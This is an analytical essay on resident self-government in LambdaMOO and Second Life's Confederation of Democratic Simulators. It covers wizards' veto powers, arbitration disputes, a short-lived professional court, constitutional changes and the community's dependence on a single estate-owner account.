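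The system also made work for the wizards, who had stopped making social decisions largely to reduce their workload. They had to study each petition that collected ten signatures, explain any refusal, write implementation notes for those they accepted and program the ones that passed.

### The return of wizardly fiat

On May 16, 1996, the wizards announced that they would make social decisions again. In their memo, which *help manners* reproduces in full, they argued that the line between technical and social questions "is not a clear one, and never can be". They had been unable to avoid making social decisions for three years, and each time they had suffered harassment that was "more than we are now willing to bear".

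The argument that no clear line separated technical from social decisions is strong. Everything in LambdaMOO consisted of code and text in a database, so every social change was also a technical one. Many technical decisions also changed what people could do to each other. Disk space was physically limited, for instance, but somebody had to decide how to divide it.

In one dispute, a resident wanted an object numbered 93939. LambdaMOO numbered its objects more or less in sequence, so he repeatedly created and destroyed objects trying to reach it, and used up hundreds of numbers that belonged to everyone. The wizard Nosredna filed a complaint through the residents' own procedure, though a wizard could have treated this as a system fault and stopped it directly. People still argued over how far wizards could act without going through official channels.

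In early 1995, LambdaMOO's software would not let an arbitrator, a resident who judged disputes, hear a case against anyone with whom that arbitrator had previously been in a dispute. A character called Tchinek noticed this, filed a dispute against every arbitrator and quickly withdrew them all, which left nobody who could judge Tchinek. By Stivale's account, the wizards patched the flaw at once. This repair was harder to classify because it was technical but also put Tchinek on trial, with two complaints already waiting. In April, residents passed a ballot stating that the justice system bound every character and that nobody could use several characters to evade it.

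Although the line between technical and social decisions is unclear, some decisions clearly belong on one side. Restarting a crashed server is technical, and deciding whether to expel Bungle is social. The wizards could have kept control of only the doubtful cases and continued to obey votes on the rest, but they claimed broader powers in the memo. They could reinterpret or veto any clause of any passed ballot if it caused difficulties that vetting had not foreseen. They could refuse to vet a petition for reasons outside the five criteria, or change the criteria themselves. They also reserved a veto over arbitrators' decisions and said they would no longer try to justify everything they did.

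The wizards insisted that residents would still have a voice, and invited them to design better institutions. But they ruled out electing a wizard whom Curtis did not trust, and setting up a "wizard machine" that would run programs with full powers and no human involvement. LambdaMOO ran on one computer at one site, and the people responsible for that computer would have to answer for whatever happened on it.

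The next day a resident proposed a ballot to approve the change. One critic compared it to "consenting to the sunrise every morning", since the wizards would do as they liked whatever the result. It passed by 321 votes to 111, with 272 abstentions. Mnookin thinks that many voters saw no point in opposing the inevitable, while others preferred government by wizards or were tired of the quarrelling. The result is weak evidence of consent, because a vote against would have changed nothing and almost two in five voters abstained.

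Petitions and ballots continued, but the results were no longer binding because the operator could veto them. Wikipedia's *LambdaMOO* describes the later ballots as a way for the community to express its opinions. Residents brought fewer disputes after the memo, and some noticed that they could now get help by persuading a sympathetic wizard to step in. Residents made no major changes to their institutions in the following year.

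### The shutdown petition

The wizards promised not to veto one kind of petition, a petition to close LambdaMOO. Any eligible voter could start one, and its fixed wording needed no vetting. If it gathered the usual number of signatures, residents would vote on it, and a tie would pass it. The wizards would then shut the world down eight weeks later.

This made it easier to abolish LambdaMOO than to reform it. The proposal on virtual rape failed with 541 votes in favor and 379 against, but the same result on a shutdown petition would have closed LambdaMOO. According to the memo, the wizards set the threshold this low because they expected some residents to be angry enough to try to force a closure by harassing them, and wanted to offer an alternative.

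On March 10, 1997, a petition to shut down LambdaMOO collected enough signatures to go to a vote. Some residents were upset that a shutdown was even possible, and asked why unhappy people did not just log off and let others stay. One signer intended to vote against the shutdown, and hoped the campaign would make people think about what they would lose. When voting closed on March 24, residents had rejected the shutdown by 1,406 votes to 95, in the largest turnout LambdaMOO had ever had.

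The petition was a weak check on the wizards because residents could use it only to shut LambdaMOO down, not to overturn a particular decision or bring back the old system. Most people who disliked the wizards' return would rather have put up with it than lose LambdaMOO. A threat of closure also works best against an operator that would lose something by closing, such as a company with subscribers, but the wizards charged nobody and had just complained that the job was unbearable. The vote showed that residents wanted LambdaMOO to continue, but very little about how they wanted it governed.

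LambdaMOO was still running in 2021, with about a dozen people active at a time, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO*. Its last official news bulletin was from 2004.

### Why the arrangement failed

The two-to-one rule made reform difficult. Mnookin found that by 1996 nearly everyone involved in LambdaMOO's politics wanted some kind of change, but no group had enough votes to get it. The wizards also wrote in their memo that the arbitration system was too entrenched for a petition to change it. If a simple majority had been enough, residents would have had an elected court by 1995 and a bill of rights as well.

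It is less clear that these would have kept the wizards from taking back control. A court that could review their decisions might have calmed their critics by giving them a fair hearing, or it might have given them another way to wear the wizards down. The rule also does not fully explain the failed ballots. Stivale attributes the failures of 1995 to a general lack of interest in politics and to drafts that left voters unsure which freedoms they would lose. Clearer drafts might have won some of those voters over.

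The wizards themselves stressed harassment. They were in a position to know, although people who are taking back power have an interest in describing their critics as abusive. The harassment continued after the wizards had given up the decisions that people used to fight about, partly because the promise of 1992 gave residents a new grievance. A wizard who made an unpopular decision was now also breaking a promise. At the end of 1995, Tchinek even filed a dispute arguing that Curtis had never had a mandate to set up the ballots.

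A shortage of willing people probably made matters worse. On most ballots, only about 20% of the eligible residents who logged on during the voting period voted. By 1994 Bruckman had seen hundreds of messages on the petitions' mailing lists, and said that she didn't have time to read them but didn't want to hand power to the people who did. Many of the earliest and most committed residents gradually stopped logging in as the politics became more bitter, according to 50 Years of Text Games. But the shutdown vote drew 1,569 people, so residents would turn out when they thought the result mattered. More volunteers still could not have taken over the wizards' part of the work, because it required access to the database.

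Curtis later took a gloomier view of the experience. In remarks quoted by 50 Years of Text Games, he said that people join each new kind of community hoping that "this time it is pure", and that human nature then disappoints them. This may be true, but it would apply to any community, including the many that have lasted decades without such a crisis.

The division of powers seems to be the main reason the system failed. The wizards promised to carry out decisions without using their own judgment, but this was impossible because they had to decide what each petition's words meant. Whichever meaning they chose, somebody could accuse them of making policy. MediaMOO's council had run into similar trouble when nobody defined its powers. A body with the authority to settle such arguments might have saved LambdaMOO's system, so the two-to-one rule did the most harm when it blocked the Judicial Review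 Board, which most of those voting supported.

Even a court would have depended on the wizards to carry out its rulings. Residents could have gained some of that power by electing a wizard, but the memo had ruled this out.

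## Courts run by residents

LambdaMOO's residents also voted to set up a system for judging disputes among themselves. Residents could vote on a rule without knowing anything about a particular person, but when one resident accused another of harassment, somebody had to find out what had happened and choose a penalty. LambdaMOO gave that job to a single volunteer. The Confederation of Democratic Simulators (CDS), the self-governing community in Second Life, later tried to give it to trained judges with a written code of procedure, but abolished the court before it had heard a case.

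### Arbitration in LambdaMOO

Mnookin's study, which Ludlow reprinted in *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias* (2001), gives the fullest description of LambdaMOO's arbitration. Any resident could file a dispute against any other, including a wizard, though many residents doubted that the wizards were bound by the result. Nobody could file against two people at once or start two disputes at the same time. The complainant had to have suffered an actual injury, but the arbitrator decided what counted as one and could interpret the term broadly.

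Anyone who had belonged to LambdaMOO for at least four months could volunteer as an arbitrator. The two parties had to agree on an arbitrator from those who had offered to take their case, and if they couldn't, they got one at random. Each dispute had its own mailing list, where any resident could comment on the facts, the procedure or the arbitrator's competence. The arbitrator heard both sides, collected evidence and posted a decision to the list. If one party refused to take part or stopped logging on, the arbitrator could decide the case without them, though the rules discouraged this.

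The loser had no right of appeal, but the other arbitrators reviewed every decision. They overturned it if at least five of them voted against it and fewer voted for it. After a reversal, either the same arbitrator tried again or a new one took over.

Arbitrators could order "almost any action within the MOO". They could reduce a resident's disk space, destroy things the resident had built, impose community service or a temporary ban, or have the resident's character permanently deleted. But an order could affect only the two parties, and only inside LambdaMOO. If a badly designed command had caused the quarrel, the arbitrator could punish the person who misused it but could not ban the command.

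Only a wizard could carry out most of these penalties. The wizards said they had to enforce any decision that survived review, until they claimed a veto in May 1996.

### The case of lucifuge2

A resident called Abraxas brought a case against a character called lucifuge2. By Mnookin's account, lucifuge2 insulted people constantly and used commands to move them without their permission to unpleasant places such as a cinder pile and "Hell". Nearly everyone agreed that this was obnoxious, but they disagreed about the penalty. It then came out that the person behind lucifuge2 had already been punished several times for almost the same behaviour as other characters.

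Some residents opposed a severe penalty because people could protect themselves with the gag command and another command that stopped a character from moving them. Some also considered the insults free speech. But one of lucifuge2's targets told the arbitrator that the constant harassment was spoiling LambdaMOO's public areas for her. She also pointed out that gagging him would leave her open to "spoofing", in which one person's text appears to come from someone else.

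Another resident asked what legitimate use the commands had and wanted them disabled. Disabling them might well have prevented more trouble than any punishment of lucifuge2, but an arbitrator had no power to do it because it would have affected everyone who used them.

The arbitrator at first proposed to reveal information about where lucifuge2 was connecting from. After discussion on the mailing list, he chose instead to put lucifuge2 into a restricted status called Time Out for two months. A resident had invented it for the case, and its name came from the way a day-care centre dealt with the resident's four-year-old. lucifuge2 could still talk to people, but he lost every command not needed for basic communication, including those for blocking others. He kept the right to file a dispute if anyone harassed him.

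The penalty stopped lucifuge2 from moving people around, but it also took away many commands he had not misused. It applied only to the character, and the person playing him had changed characters before.

The same person was the defendant in another case, Basshead v. lucifuge. The arbitrator wanted the process to be "beyond criticism", so she issued careful formal rulings about who could join the case. Her colleagues still overturned her first decision, and the penalty rose from a temporary ban to permanent expulsion. Mnookin does not say which case came first, but the number in lucifuge2's name suggests that Basshead v. lucifuge did. If so, the player returned to LambdaMOO after being expelled, did much the same thing again and got a lighter penalty.

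### Why residents lost confidence in arbitration

Arbitrators did not have to follow earlier decisions, so two people who had done the same thing could be treated differently. Residents often accused arbitrators of favouritism. Whenever someone filed a sexual harassment case, residents also reopened the argument about the guide to conduct, because no ruling could settle what the guide required.

A dispute about aircraft shows the strengths and weaknesses of deciding each case separately. Yib kept a list of outdoor rooms in LambdaMOO, and pilots had difficulty landing anywhere else. She refused to list Margeaux's helicopter pad, which was made of Swiss cheese and attached to the second floor of a house, because it did not seem outdoor enough. Margeaux replied that the list had become a public transport system and that Yib no longer owned it. They compromised, and Yib published her criteria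 and changed the code so that people could land on their own pads even if these were not listed. But nobody had decided when a useful private object becomes a public one, so the next residents to quarrel about this would have to start from the beginning.

The arbitrators also had trouble with their audience. Many posted draft decisions for comment, partly to avoid a reversal, and the mailing list for a single dispute often received hundreds of messages. One arbitrator resigned rather than put "the opinions of masses" ahead of the judgment of the only person who had heard both sides. Others tried to gain authority by writing like lawyers. In a libel dispute, one resident quoted definitions from *Black's Law Dictionary*.

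Quarrels also spread outside LambdaMOO, beyond the arbitrators' power. In one case, residents accused a man of threatening to use what he had learned about them to harass them in real life. The arbitrator could consider threats made inside LambdaMOO but could not act on anything outside it. During the case, the man deleted his own character. An observer pointed out to his accusers that he could still affect them in real life, even though they had won in a make-believe world.

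LambdaMOO's activists drew opposite conclusions from these failures. The formalizers had practical reasons for proposing an elected court, but according to Mnookin they also wanted a supreme court to show that LambdaMOO was more than a game. The resisters thought this was the mistake. Their most drastic ballot, which failed, would have abolished arbitration and left residents to deal with offenders themselves. One opponent of the elected court argued instead that it would entrench "a single set of broken rules" when LambdaMOO needed more freedom to experiment.

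Residents on both sides complained about arbitration but kept using it. One resident asked why the two camps would "conspire to keep the same structure in place".

I think the formalizers had the better remedy for uneven rulings, since judges who must follow earlier decisions have less room for favouritism. But it would have made the volunteers' work harder, because they would have had to learn the earlier cases before deciding a new one.

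### A professional court in the CDS

Before the CDS tried a professional court, it had an unpaid one. Its Scientific Council, an unelected body that interprets the constitution, also heard complaints. *Report on Scientific Council Hearing Meeting on Potential Abuses of Power* (Llewelyn, 2006) describes an April 2006 hearing that took two four-hour meetings. The outcome included giving a former citizen the right to seek redress from a current citizen for emotional distress, according to *One or two questions about N'berg legal proceedings* (Gullwing, 2006).

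That summer a newcomer called Ashcroft Burnham, an English barrister in real life, began posting plans for a legal system for Neufreistadt, one of the CDS's towns. The plans covered professional judges, juries, and rules of evidence and procedure. Murakami (2006), in *Developing a Legal System for Neufreistadt*, welcomed them as "a major shot in the arm", having not expected work on any of this to begin for several months.

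Burnham modelled the plan on English common law. Judges would apply the laws passed by the elected Representative Assembly. Where those laws did not settle a case, the judges would decide it themselves, and their decision would bind later courts unless the assembly passed a new law overruling it. LambdaMOO's arbitrators had lacked this way of building up consistent rules case by case.

Burnham gave his side in a letter posted under Virtually Blind's *ABA Journal on Lawyers in Second Life* (2007), writing that the assembly had asked him to design the judicial system, debated it for months, changed parts of it and adopted it unanimously. The new judicial branch began in October 2006 with Burnham as Chief Judge, according to the Confederation of Democratic Simulators' *Democracy in the Metaverse*. The branch's Code of Procedure, issued on December 5, ran to more than 100 pages.

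The code lasted five days. On December 10 the assembly replaced it with the five short rules in the Confederation of Democratic Simulators' *Special Commission on the Judiciary* (2006):

1. A person who wants to bring a case submits a notecard, a short text document inside Second Life, with the names of the parties and a simple statement of the facts.
2. The other side has ten days to reply in the same form.
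3. The court then meets both parties within ten days to agree on how to run the case. If they cannot agree, the court may decide.
4. Each side pays its own expenses, unless a contract or a law provides otherwise.
5. The court may rule after a trial, or earlier if everyone has had a chance to be heard. It may rule against someone who stops taking part, after ten days' warning.

The assembly also appointed a commission, open to any citizen, to examine the whole judiciary. It was to hold at least two hearings, one at a time convenient for Europeans and one for Americans, where each speaker could talk for up to five minutes without interruption.

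On January 6, 2007, the assembly passed an act that handed the court's paperwork to the Dean, the head of the Scientific Council. The council became the CDS's court again.

Burnham's court never heard a case. When it closed, one complaint was pending, from someone who said they had been banished from the town for inadequate reasons.

### Competence or control

Burnham argued that judging takes skill and that people on trial need to know the rules in advance. He said that an earlier trial, probably the hearing of April 2006, had caused intense acrimony because it had no rules of procedure. The members of the Scientific Council had no legal training, and their main jobs were to run elections and check whether bills were constitutional. He also estimated that about a tenth of the CDS's population had come partly because of the new system.

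His chief opponent, Beathan Vale, was also a lawyer. Vale, in real life Benjamin Cushman of Olympia, Washington, had once helped a Native American tribe set up a court system. According to the ABA Journal's *Fantasy Life, Real Law*, he wanted something like the US Supreme Court and objected that the CDS had a single judge who personally chose new appointees without enough oversight. The community rejected the idea of limiting participation to lawyers.

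Burnham disputed part of this, writing that two more candidates had passed the qualifying tests and were waiting for the assembly to appoint them. One was Benjamin Duranske, the lawyer who ran the Virtually Blind website. The assembly had itself asked for a formal qualification procedure. But Burnham designed the tests, which gave him considerable influence over whom the assembly could consider.

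In the January act, the Confederation of Democratic Simulators (2007) gave reasons similar to Vale's, saying that it needed to protect citizens' rights and balance the judiciary's power against that of other branches. By then the argument had also become personal. Burnham complained that Vale had repeatedly called him insane on the forums, and Vale wrote that compromise with "such an authoritarian position" was impossible.

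The critics had a good case about control, because one person who had been in the community for only a few months was judging alone, had designed the system and had written the entrance tests. But the assembly had less drastic remedies than closing the court. It had already replaced the code, and it could have appointed the two waiting candidates and asked someone else to set future tests. Closing the court also did not address Burnham's point about competence, because it returned cases to the people whose lack of training had worried him.

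Burnham exaggerated when he wrote that the council now had to invent its procedure for every case, since the January act amended the five December rules without repealing them. But those rules left the parties and the court to work out most of how each trial would run.

Under the act, a committee of assembly members was to work on a new model for the courts. In March Burnham wrote that nobody had tried to set up a formal system and that, as far as he knew, the Scientific Council had not heard a single case since it took over. The council approved its own meeting rules on January 7. According to the Confederation of Democratic Simulators' *Scientific Council Code of Procedure*, these rules do not apply when the council sits as a court, for which "separate procedures will exist". The Confederation also lists among its current laws an Arbitration Act, which allows two parties to agree in writing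 to take a dispute to an arbitrator instead.

Vale's side partly won the argument about control. The assembly can impeach members of the Scientific Council without giving a reason, which makes them answerable to elected politicians but less independent than a judge ought to be when the assembly's own conduct is in question.

### Who could carry out a judgment

LambdaMOO's arbitrators depended on the wizards, but a court in the Confederation of Democratic Simulators (CDS) could rely on the community's control over its own land. The CDS names land reclamation and banning as its only real means of enforcement, because Linden Lab does not recognise governments that residents set up. In the discussion that Murakami began, Gwyneth Llewelyn, one of the CDS's founders, called banning very weak because a banned person can return with another account. Llewelyn had more confidence in the power to take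 away land and money that a citizen had invested in the community.

These penalties affect people very unequally. A citizen who has spent two years building a house and getting to know the neighbours has a strong reason to obey the court, while a newcomer with a small empty plot loses little by leaving. According to the Second Life Fandom wiki, fines likewise work only on people who want to stay, because anyone else can "pack and go".

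In 2005 two law students opened a "Superior Court" for all of Second Life, as Claveau (2005) reported in *SL Superior Court now in session*. They offered to settle disputes under Linden Lab's community standards, Raph Koster's declaration of the rights of avatars, and general principles of law. The court had no land, so a resident who lost could presumably ignore the ruling unless Linden Lab chose to act on it.

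Real-world courts could in theory help LambdaMOO's arbitrators. Mnookin suggested adding a sentence to the log-in screen in which residents agreed to use LambdaMOO's own remedies before suing elsewhere, and thought courts would probably enforce it. This was perhaps optimistic, since a court later refused to enforce Linden Lab's arbitration clause in the Bragg case. Such an agreement would have brought more cases to the arbitrators, but they would still have needed a wizard to delete a character.

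Unpaid people did the work in both worlds. LambdaMOO started with a fairly simple procedure, and its volunteers then had to deal with hundreds of messages about each dispute. The CDS tried to settle every procedural question beforehand, so candidates studied to become judges and citizens argued over a long code when only one person had asked for a trial. LambdaMOO had frequent disputes and might have kept a few trained judges busy, but the CDS was probably too small to need any.

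### What residents gained

Residents' courts had one clear advantage over an operator's private decisions because other people could see and challenge their reasoning. EVE's players learned of CCP's case against Brisc Rubal only after he had lost his accounts. In LambdaMOO, an arbitrator who posted a draft heard objections in time to change it. lucifuge2's penalty improved as a result, since publishing his connection details would have irreversibly exposed the person behind the character.

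It also mattered that the operator did not choose the judge, especially when the operator was a party to the dispute. In the dispute over object number 93939, the wizard Nosredna had to explain in public why using up the numbers was an offence, and an arbitrator decided whether his explanation was good enough. The resident who had used them up temporarily lost some of his programming powers.

The case waiting before Burnham's court would have tested the same principle in the Confederation of Democratic Simulators (CDS). Someone who had been banished wanted a judge to examine the reasons, but nobody had ruled on the banishment when Burnham wrote his letter in March 2007. The CDS's *CDSL 23-02 Defense of the Republic Act* now allows members of the assembly and the Scientific Council, the Chancellor and estate managers to eject and ban people. A person who thinks one of these officials acted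 unfairly has good reason to want a judge who had no part in the decision.

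## Self-government on land leased from the operator

The Confederation of Democratic Simulators (CDS) can banish people because it controls the land they build on. Linden Lab leases out private regions, which are squares of virtual land, for a monthly fee. The leaseholder, called the estate owner, gets software tools for taking back plots, reshaping the terrain and banning visitors, and can require settlers to follow a covenant. Residents who have these tools can enforce their own decisions within their borders without needing an administrator to act for them.

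Lardner (2005), in *Feudal System with potential for federations emerging*, compared region owners to lords who pay rent to a sovereign in return for their powers. Owners could make most of the rules in their own regions, but elsewhere they could only try to persuade others.

Most region owners governed alone, but they could not always do as they pleased. Desmond Shang, who ran a group of Victorian-themed regions called Caledon, wrote in Sachertorte's forum thread *Bill 4-30* (2006) that full regions earned well over $1,000 a month after costs, while a complete boycott would leave $826 a month in fees to pay. Caledon's tenants therefore had some leverage even though they had no votes. The founders of the CDS wanted residents to own the land together and elect a government to run it.

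### A town on borrowed land

The community's own history on the Second Life Wiki is the fullest account of its early years. In the summer of 2004 a Linden Lab employee invited proposals for preserving the snow-covered part of the company's mainland. About twenty residents discussed a plan for a medieval Bavarian town, which Ulrika Zugzwang and Kendra Bancroft presented. Linden Lab leased the group about a third of the Anzere region for four months, then for another four. The residents named their town Neualtenburg and held their first election in January 2005.

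The town's residents had trouble paying for it. Their new government abolished taxes to attract shopkeepers, then tried to set up a casino for income. Linden Lab ended its support for such projects after other residents complained of favouritism, and in the spring of 2005 the town moved to a private region.

Every citizen there had to hold a plot and pay a monthly fee towards the lease. *A Budgetary framework for the future of the city* (Desmoulins, 2006) put the recurring budget at $210 a month in land fees, of which $195 went to Linden Lab and $15 to transaction costs.

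### How the government works

The current *CDS Constitution* of the Confederation of Democratic Simulators still ties citizenship to land. Residents who hold title to a plot under the CDS are citizens, and after 28 days they can vote and stand for office if their fees are paid up. Most plots cost about $25 a month, according to WHYY's *Democracy in the metaverse*. Each real person can have only one citizenship, so a second plot does not bring a second vote, unlike a second subscription in EVE Online.

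Citizens elect a five-member Representative Assembly every six months by single transferable vote. Three members can pass an ordinary law, and four can amend the constitution. The assembly publishes a journal recording how each member voted. It can keep part of the journal secret only if a two-thirds majority approves, another branch agrees, and there is a threat from outside the community.

Citizens also elect a Chancellor, who decides how land is used, spends the budget and appoints the estate managers who operate the software tools. The Chancellor can take a citizen's plot for a public purpose with compensation, but must not take a citizen's last plot, because a citizen without land loses the vote. The Chancellor may veto a law by publishing reasons within seven days, but may not veto a bill to remove the Chancellor, which needs four assembly votes. The Chancellor must appear before the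 assembly once a month and answer questions from any citizen.

The third branch, the Scientific Council, chooses its own members, subject to the assembly's approval. It interprets the constitution, hears disputes, runs elections, moderates the forums and reviews every ban on a citizen within 14 days.

This government serves a very small population. The Confederation of Democratic Simulators' *Financial Reports For the Month of April 2026* (2026) lists 75 citizens and six regions. In 2008, the community had about 70 citizens and four regions. Filling the assembly, the chancellorship and the smallest permitted Scientific Council takes nine people, or about one citizen in eight.

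Many CDS elections are barely contested. Under the election rules in the CDS's *Guide for New Citizens*, the council skips the poll when there are exactly as many candidates as seats. SL Newser's *CDS Election Results* (2019) reported that in November 2019 one person stood for Chancellor and six stood for the five assembly seats. The announcement named the winners but gave no vote totals, so it doesn't show turnout. The CDS now has 75 citizens, so an election could draw at most 75 voters, about a tenth as many as took part in a typical LambdaMOO ballot.

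### What changed in 2022

The CDS replaced its constitution in September 2022. Compared with the *Constitution Previous Version (valid to 09/11/2022)*, the main changes concern the Scientific Council:

| Matter | Until September 2022 | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the council | Up to nine "chairs", plus "professors" | Three to seven members |
| Approving a new law | The chairs voted on each one | Automatic, unless a member objects within seven days |
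| Grounds for sending a law back | Conflict with the founding documents, or any revenue bill | Also the council's belief that a law is against the community's interests or its citizens' documented wishes |
| Passing a law the council has sent back | No special majority specified | Four of the five assembly votes |
| Overriding the Chancellor's veto | Four assembly votes | Four assembly votes, but the council reviews the request |
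| Starting an impeachment | Officials only | Also citizens, by petition |

Routine lawmaking became easier because the council's silence now counts as approval. But the council can now also object to laws it considers unwise. Suppose the assembly votes three to two to allow glass towers in the medieval town. Even though nothing in the founding documents forbids glass towers, the council can send the law back because it thinks they would be bad for the community, and the three supporters then need a fourth vote. On a council of three, two members whom no citizen elected could presumably send the law back.

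The new text on vetoes is muddled. One article lets the assembly override the Chancellor's veto with four votes, while another lets the council "uphold or override the Veto" after reviewing the assembly's request. If the two bodies disagreed, each could cite an article in its favour, and the council interprets the constitution.

Council members are also harder to remove than before. The CDS's retrospective *Democracy in the Metaverse* describes impeachment as possible "without any further justification", which matches the older constitution. The current one requires a serious, intentional or repeated failure to uphold the member's affirmation of office. However, citizens can now start a case against an elected official themselves if a quarter of them plus one sign. With 75 citizens, that means 20 signatures, which is a lot to collect in a community where nearly everyone knows the accused.

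The CDS's code of laws also lists an amendment limiting Chancellors to two consecutive terms. The limit does not appear in the current constitution.

### Where the money goes

The CDS has published its accounts since its first full month on private land. Erato (2005) explained in *Neualtenburg Financial Report* that a non-profit cooperative's finances ought to be public. Under the *NL 5-5 Treasurer Act*, the treasurer must keep double-entry books and open records. The April 2026 report lists individual tips as small as 50 Linden dollars (L$), the local currency, worth about 20 US cents.

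From December 2025 to April 2026, the CDS spent L$1,438,092, or roughly $5,800. Nearly 96% of it went to Linden Lab for the land, and most of the rest went to converting currency. Events and advertising together made up 1%, about $58. The requests for payment in that period were for a ski dispenser, a concert at an ice-skating party and a photo contest prize.

An elected government can therefore fully control its budget and still have almost nothing to decide. The assembly can change what citizens pay and draw on savings, but Linden Lab sets by far the largest expense. In May 2026, the monthly fee for one region, Friedsee, fell from $103.19 to $59.20 under a new Linden Lab rate. The monthly saving is almost four times what the CDS had been spending each month on events and advertising.

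In April 2026 the CDS had savings of L$1.98 million (about $8,000), enough to cover eight months of fees if every citizen stopped paying. Eleven months earlier it had L$2.46 million, according to the *Financial Reports For the Month of May 2025* (2025). At that rate of decline the savings would last nearly four years, though the lower fees should make them last longer.

The government can also shrink its territory by selling regions. Under one test in the *CDSL 28-01 Region Divestment Act*, a region becomes a candidate for sale when it brings in no more than 75% of its cost for over three months and the CDS as a whole brings in no more than 90%. In the April 2026 report, three of the six regions fell below 75%. But another, Locus Amoenus, brought in more than twice its cost, and the six together covered 104% of their fees, so no region qualified for sale under that test. Citizens in Locus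 Amoenus were in effect paying for empty plots in other regions, which a commercial landlord might have stopped sooner.

### One name on the title

Despite the checks in its constitution, the CDS does not hold its land in its own name. According to a draft law that Desmoulins (2006) posted for comment in *RFC : Job Description*, Linden Lab treated each private region as the property of one real person acting through one account. That person owed the fees, whatever the neighbours had agreed among themselves, and had what the draft called "total authority" over the land.

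For the CDS, that account is Rudeen Edo. A resident called Sudane Erato controls it and uses a separate account for daily life in the world.

Early on, residents saw the danger of depending on the estate owner. When Lardner (2005) summarised how the town worked in *RFC*, a newcomer asked whether the owner could take everyone's land or sell the whole region, and what would happen if the owner vanished. Gwyneth Llewelyn, one of the founders, conceded both points.

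Llewelyn explained that the group had looked for a better arrangement. It could have set up a real company to hold the account, but that seemed excessive for a bill of $195 a month. Members would also have had to reveal their real identities, and those outside the United States might have had to prove theirs to a notary at an American embassy. A shared PayPal account would have exposed people's card details, and Linden Lab did not allow them to share a password. So the town passed a law declaring that its citizens owned the region, and relied on Erato to respect it. Llewelyn thought Erato was about as likely to take the land as Linden Lab was to shut down the virtual world the next day.

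Others were more worried. Desmoulins asked what the city would do if the owner absconded or fell ill, and warned that no law or amendment would help if citizens could not rely on the one person Linden Lab regarded as the owner. In the thread that Sachertorte joined, Pelanor Eldrich said that someone willing to leave Second Life for good would have no real loss beyond any money held as security. Shang jokingly suggested giving the owner's role to an AI.

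The software caused as much of the difficulty as the people did. Nathan Schneider, who has written a book on democratic design for online life, told the University of Colorado Boulder (2024) that autocratic notions are so built into online platforms that "you have to work against the defaults to practice democracy". The CDS had three branches of government that checked one another, but Linden Lab's software recognised only Erato's account.

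### The break with a founder

The first serious attack on the community came in early 2006. According to the Second Life Wiki, Zugzwang set out to destroy the city by deleting public buildings and other people's belongings, spreading misinformation and making legal threats. Citizens held hearings, which failed to end the conflict. They then replaced the buildings, and on June 18 they renamed the city Neufreistadt. They also named its government the Confederation of Democratic Simulators, and in October they opened a second region, Colonia Nova.

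The citizens who stayed wrote that history, and it gives Zugzwang's motives only as they saw them. Tor Karsvalt, a later head of the CDS, was more cautious, telling WHYY that the details of the Quake, as citizens now call it, were "kind of murky" and that it had involved complaints about intellectual property. There also seems to have been a claim for payment for early design work.

If Zugzwang believed that the designs were still private property, removing buildings may have felt like taking back unpaid work. That would not excuse deleting other people's homes, but it would make the quarrel a more ordinary one about who owns what a volunteer makes for a community. The history on the wiki comes close to this view when it concludes that there is no room for "unwritten agreements", however respected the citizen.

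WHYY later reported, incorrectly, that the CDS limited voting to landholders as a result of the Quake. In December 2005, Lardner had already described holding land as the condition for taking part in government. The change came with the move to private land, when the town needed people to pay the lease.

Zugzwang is still unwelcome, according to Karsvalt. But the April 2026 accounts show rent from plots on Ulrikastrasse and Kendrastrasse, which are evidently named using the two founders' first names.

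### Securing the land afterwards

The CDS now keeps historic buildings, trees and other public objects in a separate archive account. Under another law, an archivist looks after backup copies, so a new dispute with a builder should do less damage.

Protecting the title was harder. On September 14, 2006, three months after the renaming, the assembly passed the Treasurer Act and the *NL 5-6 Estate Owner Act*. The assembly updated both in 2020, and the published text does not show which clauses are original. As they stand, the rules for the estate owner are these:

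- The assembly, the Scientific Council and the Chancellor vote together on who gets the job, with a two-thirds majority needed to appoint someone or to remove them for cause.
- The estate owner must use an account that serves no other purpose, and all the money in it belongs to the CDS.
- The owner is unpaid and acts on instructions from the government.
- Two trusted people must know how to reach the owner in real life. If nobody can do so for 30 days, the head of the Scientific Council can call a meeting to appoint a successor.

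These rules deal fairly well with an owner who dies or loses interest, but much less well with one who steals. A two-thirds vote would formally remove a dishonest owner, but the same act requires a three-month transition before anyone takes over, and the removed owner would still know the password. The government would have to persuade Linden Lab to hand over the regions, or find a real-world court willing to enforce a virtual town's statute. The clause on ownership of the money would help in court, but a lawyer could easily cost more than the $8,000 in the account.

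The separation of offices has also weakened. Under the two acts, the estate owner reports each month's transactions to the treasurer, so that one person checks the other. According to the guide for new citizens, Erato fills both roles. Each act bars the officeholder from holding any other office without a waiver from the Scientific Council, so the council has presumably granted one.

The published accounts give citizens another safeguard. The monthly reports include Linden Lab's own statement of charges, so anyone can compare the treasurer's figures with the company's. A reader might catch a false entry this way, though probably only after the money was gone.

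Some laws show the dependence on one account especially clearly. Under the *CDSL 24-01 Responsible Estate Management Act*, which the CDS repealed in 2018, the Chancellor could direct that "Rudeen must place the region up for sale". The assembly could require the sale by law, but only Erato could put the region on the market.

### What residents could make Linden Lab do

The CDS has more power within its six regions than EVE's council or LambdaMOO's voters ever had, but it has no power over Linden Lab. The preamble to its constitution requires every branch to uphold Second Life's terms of service "without exception". The same sentence binds them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, with no guidance on what to do if the two conflict. In practice the terms of service would prevail, since Linden Lab could close Rudeen Edo's account.

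In 2005 Llewelyn wrote that the CDS was often in touch with Linden Lab about the single-owner problem, and expected better tools to follow. The company later let estate owners delegate many tasks to managers, but in April 2026 it was still billing Rudeen Edo, the account that had held the title in December 2005. Linden Lab is not entirely to blame, because Llewelyn also mentioned organisations that had tied ownership to themselves, which the CDS did not do because it valued its members' anonymity more.

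It also had little bargaining power, because its fees come to about $11,400 a year and losing them would barely affect a company with some 160 employees.

Larger groups of residents have had more success. In the clearest case, the tax revolt of 2003, protesters persuaded Linden Lab to stop penalising heavy builders. No elected body led the revolt. The complaints of favouritism two years later also appear to have worked, since Neualtenburg lost its place on the mainland. But the company gave up little by agreeing to them, so they are weaker evidence of residents' power than the revolt.

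Between protests, residents can use the company's open user group meetings. The server meetings cover bugs and feature ideas, according to modemworld.me's *2025 week #19* (2025), and the blog was still reporting on them in *2026 week #35* (2026). Residents can also post ideas on a company feedback site. In a discussion there of a *Proposal for Strategic Business Partnerships with Second Life Creators*, one resident blamed the cost of regions for the decline of a whole genre of role-play and pointed out that people outside America also face exchange-rate costs. Such a post gives the company information it may want, but the company has no duty to lower the price.

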